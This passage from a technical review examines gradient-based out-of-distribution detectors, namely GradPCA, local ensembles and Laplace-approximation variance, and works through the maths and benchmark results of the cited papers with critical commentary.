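The Places result looks like an anomaly. Four of the six detectors had an FPR95 of exactly 0.00 on Places but between 45 and 68 on SUN, which also contains scene photographs. On Places, the same detectors had an FPR95 of 35 to 68 with the other three networks that Wu and colleagues tested, and Seleznova and colleagues later got 71.04 when they re-ran the energy version on a related ResNet trained on ImageNet. Wu and colleagues conclude that ImageNet and Places differ greatly in gradient space, and they illustrate this with one image from each. A difference in how the images were prepared could also produce a perfect score, though nothing in the paper confirms this. Without Places, gradients still help MSP, Energy and BATS a great deal, but ReAct on ordinary features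 is the best detector by about one point.

The results on the other networks are more believable. The best gradient detector beat the best feature detector by 7.0 points of FPR95 on MobileNetV2, 5.5 on DenseNet-121 and 5.4 on a vision transformer. On CIFAR-10, KNN on reduced gradients had the lowest FPR95 on all four networks, but on three of them it beat the next best detector by less than a point. With CIFAR-100 as the novel data, it had an FPR95 of 41.28, against 43.34 for the next best.

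### NTK alignment

The class averages work because gradients of the same class tend to point in similar directions. Researchers call this NTK alignment, because the NTK comes to reflect the task during training. In a classifier, its entries become large for pairs of examples from the same class and small for pairs from different classes. A training step on a picture of a cat then mostly changes the output for other pictures of cats.

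Seleznova and colleagues, who presented GradPCA at ICLR 2026, use this pattern to shrink the calculation. If every example's gradient were equal to its class average, the NTK of C classes with m examples each would consist of C × C blocks, each filled with a single repeated number. Its non-zero eigenvalues would be m times those of the C × C matrix of inner products between class averages. For CIFAR-10, the PCA would need a 10 × 10 matrix instead of a 50,000 × 50,000 one.

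Real gradients match this picture only partly. Wu and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.47 between a CIFAR-10 test gradient and its class average, and 0.45 on ImageNet. Two random vectors of this dimension would have a cosine near zero. Mahowald and colleagues studied a ResNet-18 on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, using 500 synthetic images to stand in for the training set. The NTK of a single logit needed 31 to 41 eigenvectors to reach 95% of its total, several times the number of classes. When they grouped the images into clusters, the separate clusters could not represent 12–15% of the overall structure.

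### The GradPCA score

GradPCA needs a network with a single output, so it first reduces the logits to one number, for example the largest logit. The preparation takes one pass over the training set:

1. Compute the average gradient of each class, g¹ to gᶜ, and the mean of them all, ḡ.
2. Subtract ḡ from each class average and put the results in the columns of a matrix Ḡ.
3. Find the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the C × C matrix ḠᵀḠ.
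4. Keep the leading eigenvectors until their eigenvalues reach 99% of the total, and convert them into principal components as above.

At test time, GradPCA computes the gradient of the new input, subtracts ḡ, and projects the result onto the principal components. The score is the length of the projection divided by the length of the centred gradient, which is the cosine of the angle between them. A low score marks the input as OOD. Unlike GradOrth's score, this score does not depend on the length of the centred gradient.

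Suppose a network has four parameters and three classes, whose average gradients are (5, 1, 1, 0), (1, 5, 1, 0) and (3, 3, 4, 0). The overall mean is (3, 3, 2, 0), so the centred averages are (2, −2, −1, 0), (−2, 2, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 2, 0). Their inner products form a matrix with rows (9, −7, −2), (−7, 9, −2) and (−2, −2, 4), whose eigenvalues are 16, 6 and 0. One eigenvalue is zero because centred averages always add up to zero, so C classes span at most C − 1 directions. The eigenvector for 16 is (1, −1, 0)/√2. Summing the centred averages, weighted by its entries, and dividing by √16 gives the first principal component, (1, −1, 0, 0)/√2. The second is (0, 0, 1, 0), up to its sign. The first eigenvalue makes up only 73% of the total, so GradPCA keeps both components.

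| Input | Gradient | Centred gradient | GradPCA score (small = novel) | Score without centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, first class | (5, 2, 1, 0) | (2, −1, −1, 0) | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Familiar, between classes | (3.2, 3, 2, 0.2) | (0.2, 0, 0, 0.2) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Unfamiliar | (3, 4, 2, 3) | (0, 1, 0, 3) | 0.22 | 0.87 |
| Unfamiliar, same direction as first class | (7, −1, 0, 0) | (4, −4, −2, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

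Centring matters because all the gradients share a large common part. Without centring, that part dominates the cosine, and even the unfamiliar third input scores 0.87. Centring removes the common part but makes the score fragile for inputs near the overall mean. The second input is very close to the mean, so a deviation of 0.2 in the fourth parameter is enough to lower its score from 0.71 to 0.50. Any cosine score also ignores the gradient's length. The last input's centred gradient is twice as long as that of the first class average but points in exactly the same direction, so GradPCA scores it as perfectly familiar.

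### What the default version measures

In their main experiments, Seleznova and colleagues apply GradPCA only to gradients of the classifier layer's parameters, rather than whole gradients, to save time and memory. The paper is inconsistent about how it obtains the single output whose gradient it takes. The description of the method uses the largest logit, the experimental section says that the default averages the logits, and the appendix says that the software sums the gradients over the outputs.

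Whether the logits are summed or averaged, the classifier-layer gradient depends only on the features. Each logit is w_c · h + b_c, where h is the feature vector, so the gradient of the average logit with respect to each row of the weight matrix is h/C, where C is the number of classes. The whole gradient is C copies of h/C plus constant entries for the biases, which centring removes. GradPCA's score is then the cosine between the centred feature vector and the span of the centred class-average features, which a detector could compute in 2,048 dimensions without any gradient.

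If the output is the largest logit, the gradient of the last-layer weights is h in the row of the predicted class and zero in all other rows. Two inputs with different predicted classes then have an NTK entry of exactly zero, even with biases included, because the bias gradients are also nonzero in different rows. The block pattern in the NTK would follow from the choice of output and layer, whether or not training had aligned anything.

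This weakens Seleznova and colleagues' argument that gradients are hard to imitate because they have many dimensions. Default GradPCA, whichever of the three outputs it uses, is as vulnerable as GradOrth to an input that reproduces familiar features. The argument can apply only when the method includes earlier layers.

Some evidence suggests that including them helps. On CIFAR-10 with a pretrained network, the default version had an average FPR95 of 20.15, and a version that used the parameters of the network's fourth block had 10.43. A third version used the gradients of a batch of individual examples instead of class averages and had 3.00, the lowest of any detector in that test. This fits the other measurements, in which class averages miss much of the variation among familiar gradients. These versions need a lot of computing resources, and Seleznova and colleagues recommend them only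 for tasks with few classes.

### A guarantee in one direction

Seleznova and colleagues also develop a theory of when a score like GradPCA's can be used to prove that an input is OOD. For any detector, there is some OOD distribution on which it does no better than chance, for instance one made up entirely of inputs that the detector accepts. They therefore replace the usual goal, which depends on the unknown OOD data, with recovering the support of the ID distribution, which is the set of inputs it can produce and outside which every input is OOD.

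They justify this by saying that an input is effectively ID only if the model can classify it correctly. But the model may misclassify a blurred digit that is an ordinary member of the training distribution. And if every image contains random noise that is usually small but has no maximum size, the distribution can in principle produce any image, so no image lies outside its support.

The guarantee applies to any function h that maps an input to a vector, such as the gradient. Let S be the average of h(z)h(z)ᵀ over ID inputs z. If h is continuous at x, and h(x) has a nonzero component v orthogonal to the column space of S, then x is OOD, meaning outside the support of the ID distribution. Since v is orthogonal to the columns of S, the average of (v · h(z))² is vᵀSv = 0, so v · h(z) = 0 with probability 1. But v · h(x) = ‖v‖² > 0, so by continuity v · h is also positive for all inputs close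 enough to x. If x were in the support, those inputs would have positive probability, which is a contradiction.

In practice S is unknown, and PCA works with an estimate Ŝ. Suppose that S has rank exactly C, that its smallest non-zero eigenvalue is λ, and that the largest eigenvalue of the error S − Ŝ is at most ε in absolute value. Then an input is certain to be OOD if

s(x) < 1 − 2ε / (λ − ε),

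where s(x) is the share of the squared length of h(x) that lies in the top C directions of Ŝ. With an error of a tenth of λ, the bound is 0.78, so a gradient with 22% or more of its squared length outside the subspace proves that the input is novel. When the error reaches a third of λ, the bound is zero and the guarantee can flag nothing.

An input that passes this test may still be OOD. If the ID gradients span every direction that gradients can take, the test never flags anything, so the rank of S must be lower than the dimension of the space that all possible gradients span. The theorems omit the centring step, but this gap is minor because h can be the centred gradient.

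The rank assumption is harder to satisfy. In the ResNet-18 that Wu and colleagues measured, 38% of the squared length of ID test gradients lay outside the span of the ten leading directions, so the covariance matrix of those gradients did not have rank ten. Raising the rank would let the subspace hold nearly all of the squared length, but λ would then be one of the smallest eigenvalues, and the error would have to be even smaller. To apply the bound, an operator would also need to know λ and ε for the true distribution, but only a sample is available. In the benchmarks, GradPCA is used as an ordinary detector with a threshold, and its theory serves as motivation.

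### Six benchmarks

Seleznova and colleagues compared the detectors on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with two networks for each. One network was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection of images, and then fine-tuned on the dataset, while the other was trained on the dataset alone. All the networks came from public repositories, and every detector used the same settings throughout. For ImageNet, the ID test images came from ImageNetV2, a later set that was collected to resemble the original but on which classifiers tend to do worse.

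On the pretrained networks, GradPCA had an average AUROC of 95.96 on CIFAR-10 (FPR95 20.15), 94.01 on CIFAR-100 (FPR95 27.87) and 82.10 on ImageNet (FPR95 66.22). On networks trained from scratch, its AUROC was 92.85 on CIFAR-10 (FPR95 36.82) and 90.22 on ImageNet (FPR95 36.62). The best detector on CIFAR-100 with networks trained from scratch was GAIA-Z, which looks for irregularities in gradients with respect to the input pixels rather than the parameters. It had an AUROC of 88.60 and an FPR95 of 51.26.

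GradPCA's average scores do not always place it in the top three, although Seleznova and colleagues say it ranks there in virtually every setting. On CIFAR-10 it came fourth in AUROC with the pretrained network, and sixth in AUROC and eleventh in FPR95 with the other network. On pretrained ImageNet it came first in AUROC but fourth in FPR95. GradPCA stands out because it never fails badly. KNN was the best standard detector on pretrained CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 98.95, but fell to 61.31 on ImageNet from scratch. DICE was the best on ImageNet from scratch, with 91.72, but fell to 34.72 on pretrained CIFAR-10, far worse than guessing. Part of that inconsistency may come from the fixed settings, since Seleznova and colleagues ran DICE everywhere with a value recommended for ImageNet.

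The kernel PCA detector's results on pretrained CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are identical in all but one entry, including both averages, which suggests that one row was copied from the other. If the CIFAR-100 row is the copy, the detector's lead over GradPCA on that benchmark is unsupported.

GradPCA is fast on small images. On one workstation graphics card, it processed 1,974 to 2,654 CIFAR images per second and 103 or 128 ImageNet images per second, depending on the network. The energy score, which needs no gradient, processed 2,648 to 5,750 images per second on CIFAR and about 460 on ImageNet. KNN processed only about 90 per second on ImageNet. Preparing GradPCA with a ResNetV2-50 took 2 minutes for CIFAR-10, 10 minutes for CIFAR-100 and 90 minutes for ImageNet.

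### How pretraining changes the ranking

On the same benchmarks, the best kind of detector depends on how the network was trained. The table gives average AUROC for two detectors that measure distance from the training features, KNN and Mahalanobis, and two that detect abnormal behaviour, Energy and GAIA-Z.

| Dataset and network | KNN | Mahalanobis | Energy | GAIA-Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, pretrained | 98.95 | 98.43 | 77.96 | 73.53 |
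| CIFAR-10, from scratch | 94.06 | 90.43 | 90.88 | 97.06 |
| CIFAR-100, pretrained | 92.19 | 90.71 | 85.51 | 63.97 |
| CIFAR-100, from scratch | 83.89 | 83.72 | 84.26 | 88.60 |
| ImageNet, pretrained | 72.97 | 74.72 | 67.60 | 68.71 |
| ImageNet, from scratch | 61.31 | 43.59 | 83.85 | 72.72 |

In every pair, both distance detectors do better on the pretrained network and GAIA-Z does worse. Energy does worse in two pairs and slightly better in the third. Seleznova and colleagues suggest that general-purpose features smooth out the irregularities that detectors of abnormal behaviour rely on. At one point they advise practitioners to use distance-based methods for networks without pretraining, which contradicts their results and is probably a slip.

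GradPCA belongs with the distance methods but follows the pattern only partly. With pretraining, its AUROC was 3 points higher on CIFAR-10 and 8 points lower on ImageNet. Nearly every detector did worse on the pretrained ImageNet network. GradPCA had the best AUROC on that network, 82.10, which rose only to 85.49 when it also removed small weights as DICE does.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining, because the networks also differ in depth and partly in design. On CIFAR, the pretrained network was a ResNetV2-50 and the other was a ResNet-34. On ImageNet, the pretrained network was a ResNetV2-101 and the other was a ResNetV2-50. The paper describes the pairs as similar in architecture and accuracy. Pretraining also makes it less clear which inputs are novel. ImageNet-21k has about 21,000 categories, many of them plants and animals, so a plant photograph from iNaturalist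 may be new to the final classifier but still resemble pretraining images. Training the same architecture with and without pretraining, on data chosen to exclude the OOD categories, would separate these effects.

### Costs and limits

GradPCA stores up to one gradient-sized vector per class. In the classifier layer, the length of each vector grows with the number of classes, so the memory for that layer grows with the square of that number. Seleznova and colleagues give an upper limit of 78 megabytes for CIFAR-100 and 7.5 gigabytes for ImageNet, which has ten times as many classes. Actual memory use is lower because the 99% threshold usually keeps fewer than half of the components. Using fewer parameters reduces it further, though the CIFAR-10 results suggest that this can make the detector worse.

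The method also needs a classification task and labeled training data, because the averages and the low-rank structure both come from the classes. Seleznova and colleagues propose using guessed labels or clustering where labels are missing, but a network that predicts a continuous quantity has no classes to average over.

Finally, ID and OOD gradients have to separate. Before deployment, an operator can measure how much of the length of held-out ID gradients falls inside the subspace. The operator can't measure this for OOD inputs that haven't appeared yet, and can only approximate them with test sets such as images of house numbers or textures.

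## Movement in directions the training data leave free: local ensembles

GradOrth and GradPCA measure the part of a gradient that lies inside the familiar subspace. Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019), in *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*, measure the part that lies outside it. They explain that this part should matter because its length is proportional to how much the prediction would vary across a local ensemble, a set of slightly altered copies of the network that fit the training data about equally well.

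### Underdetermination

A prediction is underdetermined if the training data, architecture and loss function allow many values for it. Suppose a linear model has two weights and two training inputs, (1, 1) with target 2 and (2, 2) with target 4. Every pair of weights that adds up to 2 fits both points. For the new input (3, 1), the weights (1, 1) predict 4, the weights (2, 0) predict 6 and the weights (0, 2) predict 2, and the training data provide no basis for choosing among them. For the input (5, 5), all three predict 10. This prediction is fully determined even though the input lies far outside the training range, because the model is linear.

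Madras and colleagues use "extrapolation" for predictions that depend on arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, though the word can also mean predicting outside the range of the training data or with high statistical uncertainty. Their revised version, *Detecting Underspecification with Local Ensembles*, replaces "extrapolation" with "underspecification". *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) applies that term to whole training pipelines that can return many models with equally good results on held-out data from the training domain. It shows that these models can behave very differently in deployment, with examples from medical imaging, language processing and genomics. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) defines the degree of underspecification as the number of ways to fit the data that give different OOD predictions. Both definitions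 describe a dataset and a training method, whereas a local ensemble gives a score to each input.

### From flat directions to a score

Let ξ₁, ξ₂, … be the eigenvectors of the Hessian of the training loss, in decreasing order of the size of their eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …. At the end of training the gradient of the training loss is close to zero. To second order, a small parameter change δ then changes the loss by

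½ Σⱼ λⱼ (ξⱼ · δ)².

Madras and colleagues pick a number m, treat every direction after the m-th as flat, and call the span of those directions the ensemble subspace. Let U be the matrix whose columns are the flat eigenvectors, and let g(x) be the output gradient of a network with one output. The score is

E_m(x) = ‖Uᵀ g(x)‖.

Their proposition links this length to the spread of predictions. Draw a random parameter change with mean zero and covariance εI, where I is the identity matrix, and project it into the ensemble subspace to get Δ. To first order, the prediction at x changes by g(x)ᵀΔ, and the proposition states that

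E_m(x) = SD(g(x)ᵀΔ) / √ε.

The projection matrix is UUᵀ, so Δ has covariance ε UUᵀ. The variance of g(x)ᵀΔ is then ε g(x)ᵀUUᵀg(x) = ε‖Uᵀg(x)‖², and taking the square root gives the result.

In the two-point example, the flat direction is (1, −1)/√2 and m is 1. The input (3, 1) scores 1.41 and the input (5, 5) scores 0.

The proof works for any subspace, so the claim that the altered networks fit the training data equally well depends entirely on how flat the chosen directions are. Even slight curvature can add up over many directions, because the change Δ raises the loss on average by ½ε times the sum of the eigenvalues after the m-th. If a network had a million directions at the median bulk eigenvalue of the *Hessian Surgery* classifier, random changes of variance ε along all of them would raise the loss sixteen times as much as one such change along that classifier's sharpest direction.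 The local ensemble therefore preserves the loss only for very small ε, although the ranking of inputs does not depend on ε.

Finding millions of flat eigenvectors is impractical, so Madras and colleagues use the Lanczos iteration to estimate the m sharpest eigenvectors instead. They subtract from g(x) its projection onto these and take the length of what remains. This length is a residual score, so a large value means the input is novel.

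They also describe a loss-gradient version that takes the smallest score over all possible labels. Sharma and colleagues re-implemented local ensembles as a baseline for their own method and did the same with sampled labels when a network had several outputs.

### The choice of m

Madras and colleagues recommend the smallest m beyond which the training loss is relatively flat. If m is too low, the ensemble subspace includes directions that the training data constrain, and the score overstates how freely the prediction can move. If m is too high, the subspace leaves out free directions, and the score misses some novelty. *Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable machine learning in physics* (2021) instead warns that a low m omits free directions, which cannot be right because lowering m only adds directions to the subspace.

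Suppose a network has four parameters and Hessian eigenvalues 100, 10, 0.01 and 0. The table gives the scores of three inputs for each m. It lists each gradient's components along the four eigenvectors, in the same order as the eigenvalues.

| Input | Gradient | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | (4, 2, 0.1, 0) | 4.47 | 2.00 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Novel, moves the third direction | (1, 0.5, 1, 0) | 1.50 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0 |
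| Novel, moves the fourth direction | (1, 0.5, 0, 1) | 1.50 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With m = 0 or 1, the familiar input looks the most novel, because its gradient is long in the sharp directions. With m = 3, the first novel input has the same score as the familiar one. Only m = 2 separates both novel inputs from the familiar one.

Trying several values of m takes little extra compute, since one run that finds the top M eigenvectors also provides the scores for every smaller m. Choosing the best value is harder, because without examples of novel inputs an operator has no data for tuning it. Madras and colleagues suggest that the distribution of eigenvalues could guide the choice but leave this to future work. Memory also limits m. For their largest network, with 1.37 million parameters, they used 3,000 eigenvectors, which take about 16 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. They note that a larger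 m could have improved some of their results.

### Agreement with trained ensembles

Madras and colleagues tested the proposition on four small tabular datasets: Boston house prices, diabetes progression, the age of abalone and wine quality. For each dataset, they trained 20 networks that differed only in their random seed. For every test input, they compared the networks' average local ensemble score with the standard deviation of their predictions. The Pearson correlations were 0.76 for Boston, 0.50 for diabetes, 0.76 for abalone and 0.87 for wine. Predictions varied ten times as much across networks for diabetes as for the other datasets, which they attribute to noisier data.

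These are substantial correlations for a method that needs only one trained network, but the test averages the score over 20 networks, and a score from one network would be noisier. The test also doesn't show that the flat directions are responsible for the correlations. Unusual inputs may simply have longer gradients, and Madras and colleagues do not report the correlation for the plain gradient length, which is the score with m = 0.

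Their second test used a toy problem with training inputs drawn from the intervals [−1, 0] and [1, 2], targets of sin(4x) plus noise, and test inputs from −3 to 4. The predictions of an ensemble of 20 networks disagreed most below −1 and above 2, and much less between 0 and 1, although that gap also had no training inputs. For one of these networks, removing just two eigenvectors gave an AUROC above 90% for detecting inputs outside the training intervals, and removing ten (m = 10) worked best. With larger m, the method started to remove flat directions that it should keep.

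The score worked even when some of the estimated eigenvectors were far from the true ones. Madras and colleagues suggest this is because the ensemble subspace has relatively few dimensions, so the errors are mostly orthogonal to it. That explanation is doubtful here because the network has 22 parameters (two layers of three hidden units, assuming every unit has a bias). With m = 10, the ensemble subspace would have 12 dimensions, more than half of the total.

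The toy result also has a confounder, since some of the detector's success may come from the network's predictions leaving the range of the targets. According to the paper's appendix, the score is the smallest value obtained from the loss gradient over ten candidate targets between −1 and 1. For squared error, this multiplies the local ensemble score by the distance from the prediction to the nearest candidate. If the candidates are evenly spaced, that distance is at most 0.11 for predictions between −1 and 1, but it grows without limit outside that range.

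### Blind spots built into the training data

Madras and colleagues could not tell from ordinary OOD benchmarks whether a prediction was underdetermined, so they built datasets in which they knew it was. To the four tabular datasets they added extra features, each a weighted average of two existing ones. During training the extra features carried no new information, so the network could rely on them or on the originals. For the novel test inputs, they drew the extra features independently of the originals, but each value was still ordinary on its own, as with the input (3, 1) in the regression example.

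Local ensembles beat three baselines for every number of extra features tested, and adding noise to those features made little difference. The baselines measured the distance to the nearest familiar input, using the raw features, all the network's activations or only those of the last hidden layer. The networks had roughly 2,500 parameters, and the method removed up to 2,000 eigenvectors, so it treated as little as about a fifth of the parameter space as free.

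The harder test used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels for 40 attributes. Madras and colleagues trained a classifier to predict one attribute, either "male" or "attractive", on images in which it always matched a second one, either eyeglasses or a hat. The classifiers were wrong on 1% to 6% of test images where the two attributes matched and on 90% to 98% of those where they differed, so the classifiers had learned to look for the glasses or the hat. The table gives the AUROC for detecting the mismatched images, with 500 images of each kind.

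| Score | Male, eyeglasses | Male, hat | Attractive, eyeglasses | Attractive, hat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local ensemble, loss gradient | 77.0 | 68.4 | 45.4 | 45.6 |
| Local ensemble, output gradient | 36.4 | 54.4 | 51.9 | 58.2 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 73.8 | 67.7 | 46.1 | 43.3 |
| Best nearest-neighbour baseline | 58.9 | 57.8 | 52.1 | 54.7 |

Madras and colleagues conclude that their method is best in most settings. One of its two versions comes first in three of the four columns, but which version wins varies, and an operator would not know in advance which to use. The output-gradient version, which is the one the proposition describes, did worse than guessing on the first task.

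The loss-gradient version gains little over plain confidence. With two classes, if the network gives one a probability of p, the prediction errors for the two possible labels are p and 1 − p. The smaller error is 1 minus the maximum softmax probability, which is the baseline's novelty score. The local ensemble multiplies this score by the length of the logit gradient's residual, which changed the AUROC by −0.7 to 3.2 points across the four tasks. Madras and colleagues also noticed that the two scores were closely related.

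Madras and colleagues looked for the cause of the uneven results in the eigenvalues. The loss-gradient version failed on the two "attractive" tasks, where the eigenvalues were larger. The two tasks on which the method significantly beat the baselines had smaller negative eigenvalues relative to the largest positive one, and a larger m also helped on them. A large negative eigenvalue means that the training loss would fall further in some direction, so the other networks may not have been close enough to a minimum. Another possible cause is that a local ensemble contains only small changes to one network, while a network that classifies the face instead of the glasses may have very different parameters. They acknowledge that their method cannot replace a full ensemble, whose members can settle in separate minima.

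### Choosing examples to label

In their last experiment, Madras and colleagues used the score for active learning, in which a model selects the examples to be labelled next. They started with 20 labelled images, two per class, from MNIST (handwritten digits) or Fashion-MNIST (clothing). In each round they trained a network, scored 500 random unlabelled images with the loss-gradient version, and added the ten highest-scoring images with their labels.

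On both datasets, this led to lower error than adding ten random images, and the advantage grew in later rounds. Using more than ten eigenvectors did not help. However, random selection was the only baseline. The loss-gradient score already includes the network's confidence, so the experiment does not show whether using the flat directions works better than simply labelling the images the network is least sure about.

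### Curvature measured on new inputs

Local ensembles use the curvature of the loss on the training data. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2026) instead measures the curvature of the loss on the test images. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the largest eigenvalue of the parameter Hessian was 203 on CIFAR-10 test images, 1,228 on similar novel images and 3,417 on very different ones, such as digits and textures. The corresponding values for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet were 702, 1,171 and 1,972.

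These measurements show that the loss curves more strongly on novel images, but not that the extra curvature lies in directions that the training data leave free, so they do not test the premise of local ensembles. Park and colleagues' detector, FOLD, scores an input by the curvature of an energy function with respect to the last layer's features. It does not use the parameter Hessian, so it avoids the computation that parameter-space calculations require.

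### When the Hessian has no inverse

Other methods estimate the variance of a prediction by inverting the Hessian. In the Laplace approximation, the variance is Σⱼ (ξⱼ · g)² / λⱼ, and some methods based on influence functions also divide by the eigenvalues. Madras and colleagues argue that such methods become unreliable when the model is underdetermined and some eigenvalues are close to zero. Two directions with eigenvalues of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁸ are both effectively flat, but the second gets ten thousand times the weight. A small estimation error can also make a tiny eigenvalue negative, which can make the estimated variance negative. The local ensemble score avoids these problems by weighting all flat directions equally and ignoring the sharp ones. It also takes less computation on a stream of inputs, because the eigenvectors can be reused, whereas methods that invert the Hessian implicitly must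 solve a new system for each input.

Li, Kyrillidis and colleagues had already proposed a related score in *Approximate Newton-based statistical inference using only stochastic gradients* (2018). Classical statistics estimates the covariance of fitted parameters as H⁻¹SH⁻¹, where H is the Hessian and S is what machine learning calls the empirical Fisher matrix, averaged over the training examples. A neural network's Hessian has no inverse, so Li and colleagues use the pseudo-inverse H⁺, which inverts only the non-zero eigenvalues. They interpret the null space of H⁺SH⁺ as the directions in which the confidence interval is infinitely wide. Their score is the length of the output gradient's component in that null space, divided by the gradient's full length. It lies between 0 and 1 and, unlike the local ensemble score, does not depend on the gradient's length.

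Li and colleagues tested the method on a network with one hidden layer that distinguished shirts from T-shirts in Fashion-MNIST. They compared the original images with randomly perturbed copies and with adversarial copies, in which every pixel moves by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss. The maximum change per pixel was the same for both kinds of copy. The random copies scored about ten times as high as the originals, and the adversarial copies about ten times as high as the random ones. All the scores were small, so nearly all of each gradient lay outside the null space, but they were well above rounding error. The experiment covers only one small network and one pair of classes, and Li and colleagues give no detection rates.

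The usual reply to Madras and colleagues' argument is that the Laplace weights are really 1/(λⱼ + α), which never exceeds 1/α, so the singularity disappears. Here α is the precision (inverse variance) of a prior over the parameters. Miani's thesis states the Bayesian interpretation in a section heading, "The posterior matches the prior along the kernel", where the kernel is the null space. This means that training leaves the uncertainty unchanged in directions about which the data give no information.

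The reply is correct, but it replaces the choice of m with a choice of α. In the two-point regression example, α = 0.1 gives a variance of 20.8 for the input (3, 1) and 4.95 for (5, 5), so (3, 1), the underdetermined input, ranks as more uncertain. With α = 1 the variances are 2.7 and 4.5, and the order reverses. With α = 100, (5, 5) has about five times the variance of (3, 1), close to the ratio of their squared lengths, so the score depends on little more than the length of the gradient. A large α therefore has the same effect as m = 0.

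Sharma and colleagues found that their Laplace baseline needed a large value for a constant like α to predict accurately, especially in classification. This large value concentrated the posterior almost entirely on the trained parameters.

Miani, Roy and Hauberg (*Bayes without Underfitting*, 2024) address this loss of accuracy by allowing uncertainty only in the null space of the GGN. Moving a linearised network's parameters within that space leaves every training prediction unchanged, so the added uncertainty cannot worsen the fit. Their algorithm projects onto the null space without storing the GGN, and they applied the approach to vision transformers with 28 million parameters. If every null-space direction gets a variance of 1, as in Miani's thesis, Madras and colleagues' proposition implies that the variance of a linearised prediction is the square of a local ensemble score, with the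 GGN in place of the Hessian and m equal to the GGN's rank.

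## Weighting the gradient by Fisher information, and the Laplace approximation

A local ensemble divides parameter directions into those that the training data constrain and those that they do not, though most directions lie somewhere in between. The Laplace approximation instead gives each direction its own variance, small where the loss curves sharply and large where it is flat, and uses these to compute a variance for each prediction. SCOD (Sketching Curvature for Out-of-Distribution Detection), which Sharma and colleagues built on this approximation, also weights the result by the Fisher information of the test input.

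### From the training loss to a Gaussian over parameters

In a Bayesian treatment, the parameters have a probability distribution before training, the prior, and the data turn it into another one, the posterior. The usual prior makes every parameter an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1/α, where α is the prior precision. Squared error (with the ½) and cross-entropy are both negative log-likelihoods, so the posterior satisfies

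−log p(θ | data) = Σₙ ℓ(f(xₙ, θ), yₙ) + ½α‖θ‖² + constant.

The right-hand side is the training loss with weight decay, a common penalty on large parameters. Training therefore looks for the most probable parameters, θ*. At a minimum the first derivative is zero, so a second-order expansion around θ* leaves only the constant and the term

½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ (H + αI) (θ − θ*),

where H is the Hessian. A distribution whose negative logarithm is quadratic is Gaussian, so the approximate posterior has mean θ* and covariance (H + αI)⁻¹.

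This fails if H has an eigenvalue below −α, because a covariance matrix can't have negative eigenvalues. The standard remedy is to replace H with the GGN, G, which gives Σ = (G + αI)⁻¹.

The last step goes from parameters to predictions. Near θ*, the network's output is approximately linear in its parameters:

f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ*) + J(x)(θ − θ*).

A linear function of a Gaussian vector is Gaussian. The outputs at x therefore have mean f(x, θ*), which is the trained network's own prediction, and covariance

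V(x) = J(x) (G + αI)⁻¹ J(x)ᵀ.

For a single output with gradient g, the linearised Laplace approximation gives a variance equal to the sum of (g · vᵢ)² / (λᵢ + α) over the eigenvectors vᵢ of G. This variance covers only the uncertainty about the function, so the noise variance must be added when predicting an actual measurement.

Replacing the Hessian H with the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix G is equivalent to linearising the network in its parameters, because H and G are equal when the network is linear in its parameters. *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization* (Immer, Korzepa and Bauer, 2020) therefore treats the replacement as a change of model.

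### When the Gaussian is exact

For regression with Gaussian noise, the linearised model is ordinary Bayesian linear regression with the output gradients as inputs. Its posterior is exactly Gaussian with covariance (G + αI)⁻¹, so V(x) is its exact predictive variance. The posterior mean is exactly θ* only if training reached the minimum of the penalised loss with the same α. The variance is exact even if training stopped early or α was changed afterwards, because the posterior covariance in linear regression does not depend on the targets. For the original network, V(x) is still an approximation.

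For classification, the linearised model is a form of logistic regression, and its posterior is not Gaussian. The formula is then exact for yet another model. Khan, Abedi and colleagues (2019), in *Approximate Inference Turns Deep Networks into Gaussian Processes*, prove that (G + αI)⁻¹ is the posterior covariance of a linear regression with transformed targets

ỹₙ = J(xₙ)θ* − Λₙ⁻¹rₙ

and noise covariance Λₙ⁻¹. Here rₙ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs and Λₙ is the second derivative. The proof needs Λₙ to have an inverse. For a softmax classifier it has none, because adding the same constant to every logit changes nothing, so the result applies after one fixes one of the logits.

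The approximation treats an easy training example as a very noisy measurement. In a two-class network with one logit, Λ is p(1 − p) and the noise variance is 1/Λ. If the network classifies a training example with a logit of 10, a probability of 99.995%, the noise variance is about 22,000. The example therefore barely constrains the parameters, even though the network fits it almost perfectly.

Khan and colleagues also rewrite the approximation without parameters. Let K(x, x′) = J(x)J(x′)ᵀ/α, which is the NTK divided by α. For a single output, the variance is

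V(x) = K(x, x) − K(x, X) [K(X, X) + Λ⁻¹]⁻¹ K(X, x),

where X stands for all the training inputs and Λ is the diagonal matrix of the Λₙ. The first term is the squared length of the gradient divided by α, which is the variance before any training. The second is the amount that the data removed. An input whose gradient is orthogonal to every training gradient keeps its full prior variance.

The scores of the most novel inputs therefore come directly from the prior, and the usual prior, an independent Gaussian over the weights, is hard to defend. Cinquin, Pförtner and colleagues (2024), in *FSP-Laplace*, argue that this prior looks uninformative but encodes false assumptions, such as independence between weights, and causes known problems as networks get deeper. They also consider it virtually impossible to choose a good prior over individual weights, because nobody can interpret them. They instead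 put the prior on the function the network computes, where a modeller can specify properties such as smoothness or periodicity.

### Predicting with the linearised network

To turn the Gaussian over parameters into predictions, one can either draw parameters from it and run the original network with each draw, or use the linearised network throughout. Immer and colleagues argue for the linearised network, because the Gaussian is that network's posterior.

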